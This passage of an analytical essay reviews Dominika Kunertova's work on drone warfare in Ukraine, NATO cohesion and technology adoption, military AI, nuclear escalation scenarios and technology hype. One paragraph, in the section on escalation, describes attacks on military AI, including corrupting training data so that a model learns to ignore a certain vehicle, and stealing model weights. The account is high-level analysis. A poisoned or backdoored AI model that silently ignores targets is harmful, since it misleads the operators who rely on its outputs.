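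Sceptics of a drone revolution also have good arguments. *The drone revolution?* traces many of them to Stephen Biddle, who argues that armies survive new firepower by dispersing, hiding and combining different kinds of forces. On his view, a new weapon helps or hinders such an army but does not decide the outcome alone. Antonio Calcara and colleagues, whom Kunertova cites on the weakness of large drones, argue that good air defences prevent drones from giving attackers a decisive advantage. CNAS, a Washington think tank, also concluded in February 2024 that the war had brought evolution rather than revolution, though it wrote before drones caused most of the casualties. Mandle (2025) makes a similar case and suggests that a revolution may depend on full autonomy.

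Another objection is that Ukraine is an unusual case. The University of Glasgow's *Is Ukraine the future of war?* attributes its use of drones largely to a shortage of artillery shells, which it could partly make up for with £200 hobby drones and grenades. Neither side has much air power to fall back on. Meduza's *The weapons of tomorrow* (2025) notes that Russia has only a few hundred modern aircraft and flies them far less intensively than Western coalitions did over Iraq and Yugoslavia. Because Russia never suppressed Ukraine's air defences, its jets stay dozens of kilometres behind the front. This is good evidence for Kunertova's thesis that the effect of drones depends on who controls the air. It also means the war can't show how the same drones would fare against an army with a strong air force.

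*The drone revolution?* tries to move beyond the dispute by asking what kind of war is being fought, what each side wants and which drones each has. Its approach is similar to Kunertova's but puts more weight on politics. It predicts that drones will make less difference in conventional wars, where they compete with many other weapons, than in civil wars or foreign interventions. The war in Ukraine is hard to reconcile with that prediction, because it is a very large conventional war in which drones have come to dominate the fighting.

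Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a revolution. If it means a change in how soldiers fight, move and die, the evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports Peterson's side, and Kunertova's 2023 wording is out of date. If it means that drones can win a war by themselves, she and the other sceptics are still right. These different definitions may explain why specialists remain divided. *New research on expert-media gaps in perceptions of drone warfare* (2025), from the Peace Research Center Prague, describes a study by Zakir Rzazade, who found that journalists were more inclined to accept the revolutionary view while experts disagreed among themselves.

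In *Learning the Right Lessons*, Kunertova gives drones more credit than she had in 2023. She writes that hobby drones were now used as ammunition as well as cameras, that they achieved more for their cost, and that ground forces had to pay more attention to the air above them. She still rejects the idea that drones are a "silver-bullet solution" for strategic victory and stresses how hard it is to develop new systems and fit them into an army.

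Integrating drones into the armed forces has proved difficult. Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (2026) finds that specialised drone units destroy targets very well but are hard to use in major offensives. They respond well to simple incentives, such as credit for each target destroyed, but less well to complex tasks, such as supporting other branches in battle. They also take trained people whom both armies need elsewhere.

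Her forecast that future wars would involve drones on land, at sea and in the air has held up even better. She already had evidence for it by 2023, when the Bulletin article described how Ukraine attacked the Sevastopol naval base with aerial drones and explosive boats together. Ground robots have since become routine. Bidochko (2026), in *Drones, Robots and New Cost of War*, reports that Ukrainian forces used them for more than 66,000 supply and evacuation missions in the first half of 2026. In some units, robots carry out up to 90% of supply runs to the front. Armies prefer to send robots because drones have made the last few kilometres of a supply route so dangerous for people.

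### Artificial intelligence and autonomy

In *Learning the Right Lessons*, Kunertova also writes that artificial intelligence research is "promising major breakthroughs" in autonomous drone operations and in support for command and control. This view of the future is more hopeful than her 2021 brief on military robots. In her April 2025 paper, she found "limited military use of AI on the battlefield" and wrote that cheap, incremental improvements had proved crucial in Ukraine while futuristic swarms had not.

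That paper describes two uses of artificial intelligence. One is in software that handles information. Ukraine's Griselda system uses artificial intelligence to collect intelligence data for programs such as Delta, which gives commanders a shared picture of the battlefield, and Kropyva, which helps them plan. This shortens the time between finding a target and attacking it, but people can still make the decisions. The other use is on the drone itself. If jamming cuts the radio link, a drone that can navigate or recognise its target may be able to complete the attack without its pilot. The Ukrainian government has encouraged projects of this kind since September 2023.

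The first use has clearly become very important. In *Ukraine's Drone War*, a 2026 Hudson Institute report, Kasapoğlu argues that uncrewed systems, combat data and human command have fused so closely that the two sides now fight at machine speed. That description still includes human command, so it doesn't show that drones choose their own targets.

Progress on the second use is harder to measure, partly because a person may fly a drone for most of its route and leave only the last few hundred metres to software. In early 2024 CNAS found that people still piloted most drones. Kunertova described swarms as futuristic, but Ukraine has recently used them. Optical fibre has reduced the need for autonomy. A drone on a cable is immune to radio jamming and leaves its pilot in control until impact, though the cable limits its range. Ukraine's Arms Monitor cites reports that Russia has extended that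 range to between 50 and 65 km, far enough to reach Ukrainian supply hubs.

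## Work on NATO's future, later fellowships and public commentary

In *The War against Ukraine Shapes NATO's Future*, a 2022 ETH Zurich brief, Kunertova and Niklas Masuhr wrote that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had revitalised NATO and marked the return of American leadership. They also expected dilemmas that could endanger the alliance's cohesion, meaning how far allies agree on political aims and act together militarily to achieve them. In a brief on European defence policy that year, Kunertova wrote that the shock of the invasion had led several governments to rethink their defence and their dependence on Russian energy, but that old tensions remained and larger changes would take time.

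### What holds the alliance together

In *Assessing NATO's cohesion* (2024), Kunertova and the political scientist Olivier Schmitt accept that Russia gave NATO a unifying threat but argue that this isn't enough to keep it together. They add three other "drivers" of cohesion: norms, institutions and leadership. These matter because a threat affects allies unevenly. Russia is a more immediate danger to Estonia than to Portugal, so the same war can lead them to adopt different policies unless something else keeps them aligned.

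Kunertova and Schmitt assess cohesion by how far allies coordinate their political objectives and how effective their strategies are for achieving them. An alliance can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, in a later report on artificial intelligence, Kunertova imagined allies who agree to build AI-enabled forces but lack the money and workable national plans to do it.

The article also stresses that people and governments inside NATO shape its cohesion by their own choices. It belongs to a collection that Hofmann (2025) introduces in *Organizing European security in yet another geopolitical era*, and it uses the collection's vocabulary. "Architects" have a master plan for European security and invest heavily in it. "Bricoleurs" compromise and make do with existing arrangements, while "agnostics" care little about the subject and need concessions before they join in.

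Kunertova and Schmitt apply these three types to NATO. Hofmann also describes a fourth, "spoilers", who use or neglect organisations as it suits them. Hofmann notes that Donald Trump has threatened to leave the alliance and that the American commitment is "not a given". This may be NATO's largest political risk, and the spoiler type seems relevant to it. In the cohesion article's terms, this can count as a weakening of leadership, but a leading ally that bargains over its commitment poses a different problem from one that has lost interest.

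Kunertova and Schmitt conclude from three scenarios modelled on the war that cohesion suffers most during prolonged security crises. This is plausible, because costs build up over a long war and voters have time to replace the governments that made the first promises.

The war is now in its fifth year, and the evidence so far is mixed. Allies have raised defence spending sharply and agreed on the 5% target, which does not suggest that the alliance is breaking up. But Europeans may be spending more partly because they doubt that Americans would come to their aid, which would make the increase a sign of weaker trust. The length of the war also probably doesn't explain the trouble with Washington, since Trump was already threatening to leave NATO in his first term, before the full-scale invasion.

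### How NATO acquires new technology

*NATO and Emerging Technologies* (Herzog and Kunertova, 2024) examines whether the alliance's way of developing weapons suits emerging and disruptive technologies. NATO has long worked from the top down, identifying a specific threat and supporting the production of equipment to counter it, usually through established partnerships with the defence industry. This works when officials know what they need and a defence contractor can build it.

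Many of the newer technologies are dual-use (civilian and military), and their military value may not be clear at first. According to the summary by the Naval War College Review (2024), which published the article, the industrial base has expanded well beyond traditional defence contractors. Herzog and Kunertova conclude that NATO must "innovate itself", changing how it develops, adopts and standardises technology as well as which technologies it buys.

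The argument fits Ukraine's hobby drones better than it fits hypersonic missiles. The drones came from the consumer market, and NATO's planners could hardly have ordered them in advance. Hypersonic missiles have no civilian buyers, so the older approach still seems suitable for them.

Kunertova made more detailed proposals two years later in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (2026). She wants a code of conduct for AI companies that work with NATO, a trusted group of suppliers, and rules for civilian software engineers who work in war zones. NATO could also help military hardware makers work with software developers. But she also wants allies to examine their dependence on outside technology. These aims partly conflict, because an alliance that uses commercial firms more will usually depend on them more.

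### Later posts and public commentary

Kunertova was a postdoctoral research fellow in the International Security Program at Harvard's Belfer Center in 2025–2026. Her Belfer Center page lists ETH Zurich among her past positions, so she had left ETH by then, although a RUSI profile still describes her as a senior researcher there.

She also became a nonresident senior fellow in the Transatlantic Security Initiative at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. She is an affiliate researcher at Charles University's Peace Research Center in Prague.

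Alongside her academic work, Kunertova writes for officers, officials and general readers. The Belfer Center lists her commentary in the American defence website War on the Rocks, the French-language site Le Rubicon and RUSI Newsbrief. She also wrote an article for The Conversation and gave an interview to the Bulletin.

### Artificial intelligence and the risk of escalation

Kunertova's 2026 report is her fullest statement on military AI. NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist funded the project behind it through its 2025 grants, and the Atlantic Council ran the project. The research used published sources and expert interviews, followed by a closed workshop in Washington and a set of future scenarios.

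Kunertova expects AI to matter most in the two areas she had described in 2025: software that supports commanders' decisions and onboard autonomy for weapons and vehicles. For instance, a drone without satellite navigation can work out its position by comparing its camera view with stored satellite images.

In 2021 Kunertova wrote that fully autonomous systems were still in the future. She now thinks that drones that navigate, recognise a target and guide themselves onto it are likely to spread. She still wants close human oversight and clear rules of engagement for autonomous defences.

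The report examines how an enemy might attack such systems, which depend on data, algorithms and computing power. An attacker could target any of these, for example by corrupting the data used to train a model, stealing the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) or cutting the power to a data centre. The experts Kunertova consulted thought the most likely attacks were blinding sensors, feeding systems misleading information, damaging undersea cables and spying on suppliers' laboratories. They considered people more vulnerable than any technical component, because people fall for phishing, trust machines too readily and lose skills they no longer practise.

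Kunertova concludes that military AI creates no new kinds of vulnerability beyond existing cyber risks, though attacks can have worse consequences. She is convincing about the consequences, but her claim that the vulnerabilities are of familiar kinds is debatable. Engineers can usually fix a flaw in ordinary software by correcting the code, but a model trained on corrupted data may have learned to ignore a certain vehicle even though its code has no faults. Its operators may not notice until the vehicle appears.

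She emphasizes the electromagnetic spectrum, which armed forces use for radio, radar and satellite navigation. Digital forces need these links, so jamming them can do as much damage as hacking. She recommends that NATO plan for the spectrum from the start of an operation and rehearse backup ways of communicating. But she notes that jamming has little effect on vehicles that use no communication or navigation links. Lasers and high-power microwaves can damage such vehicles directly, but they have a short range and need a lot of power.

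In the most unusual part of the project, Kunertova wanted to know whether military AI makes governments more likely to use a small nuclear weapon against a swarm of drones. A government might consider this because a nuclear explosion releases an electromagnetic pulse that can disable electronics. When the explosion occurs at an altitude below 30 km, the pulse affects a radius of roughly 5 to 16 km.

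Workshop participants considered a fast, lethal attack by AI-enabled drones on the Baltic region and compared seven possible responses. They favoured diplomacy and electronic warfare, followed by conventional strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. They considered economic sanctions slower. They judged the nuclear option the least probable and most escalatory, and agreed that its use over NATO territory would be unacceptable. Kunertova concludes that the use of AI does not in itself lower the nuclear threshold, and that governments respond to the target, the damage and the casualties.

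The conclusion is reasonable for NATO, but the workshop provides weak evidence about Russia. The participants were policy experts and scholars who met in Washington and chose a response on NATO's behalf. Kunertova also set out to study the danger of an adversary using a nuclear weapon against NATO's own AI systems. She writes in the report that Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine explicitly includes drones among the aerospace attacks that could justify nuclear use, and that some experts inside and outside Russia regard a nuclear pulse as a form of electronic warfare. A panel of Western experts can't show how influential these views are in Moscow.

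Kunertova is more worried about accidents. AI shortens the time for decisions, and commanders under pressure may rely on outputs they can't check. Complex systems also fail in ways that look like sabotage, so a government might mistake a malfunction for an attack. She recommends that allies agree on what would trigger a response and delegate authority to commanders before a crisis. Delegation would prevent paralysis, but it would leave political leaders less time to discover that a supposed attack was a software fault. Her recommendation therefore depends heavily on NATO being able to tell interference from failure, which she says it must learn to do.

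The report's scenarios combine two uncertainties: whether AI gives armed forces a real advantage, and whether it makes their adversaries feel more threatened.

| Scenario | Real military advantage from AI? | Adversaries more threatened? | Kunertova's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded opportunism | Yes | No | Most plausible |
| Brave new world | Yes | Yes | Less likely, but the most dangerous |
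| Minority report | No | Yes | Most deceptive, because hype drives strategy |
| AI fatigue | No | No | Least likely |

It is not obvious why guarded opportunism should be the most plausible. If AI gave NATO a substantial advantage, Russia would presumably feel more threatened. Kunertova answers that the risks would remain familiar and manageable with good cyber security and reliable power supplies, which explains how NATO might cope but not why its rivals would stay calm.

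### Technology hype as foreign policy

The "minority report" scenario is closely related to Kunertova's research at Harvard on technology hype, meaning inflated claims about what a technology can do. She had already addressed the subject in a 2022 chapter that called hypersonic weapons "emerging, disruptive, political". In February 2023 she gave a paper at West Point on technology hype and security dilemmas, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe.

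She presented the Harvard project at a Belfer Center seminar, *Busting Tech Hype*. Its central idea is that governments use hype as a deliberate foreign policy strategy. According to the Harvard Kennedy School, the project aims to develop a theory of hype for security studies, trace the causes of hype and its effects on international security, and recommend ways to counter it.

In her 2026 report, Kunertova describes how hype about autonomous weapons could become dangerous even if the technology disappoints, because the risk comes from leaders believing that the weapons are unstoppable. When officials and companies announce breakthroughs, other governments could fear that they are falling behind and rush prototypes into use before finishing the safety evaluations. Nuclear powers might interpret a routine exercise as cover for a surprise attack, or better surveillance as a threat to the weapons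 they would need for retaliation.

This account persuasively describes how fear can spread, but it is harder to show that governments spread it on purpose. A leader who boasts about a new missile may be trying to frighten rivals, or may believe what the engineers reported. The difference would show up in private records. Kunertova had such records for Canada in the 1950s, but researchers have little access to comparable papers from Moscow or Beijing today.

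Identifying hype also requires judging reliably what a technology can do, and such judgements can quickly become outdated. Kunertova's doubts about hypersonic missiles have held up well so far, but her early assessments of small drones were too cautious. Officials who dismissed every ambitious claim about drones in 2022 would have prepared badly for the war that followed.

Her advice on deterrence is also in some tension with her work on hype. In the 2026 report she recommends "deterrence by ambiguity", in which NATO shows that its forces are resilient but keeps the workings of its most sensitive AI systems secret. Secrecy would make those systems harder to attack, but it would also leave Russia to guess what they can do, and in her hype scenario exaggerated guesses of this kind make a crisis dangerous. She asks NATO to preserve accountability inside the alliance and to educate the public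 about AI's limits. These measures may reduce hype at home but would do less to reassure an adversary.
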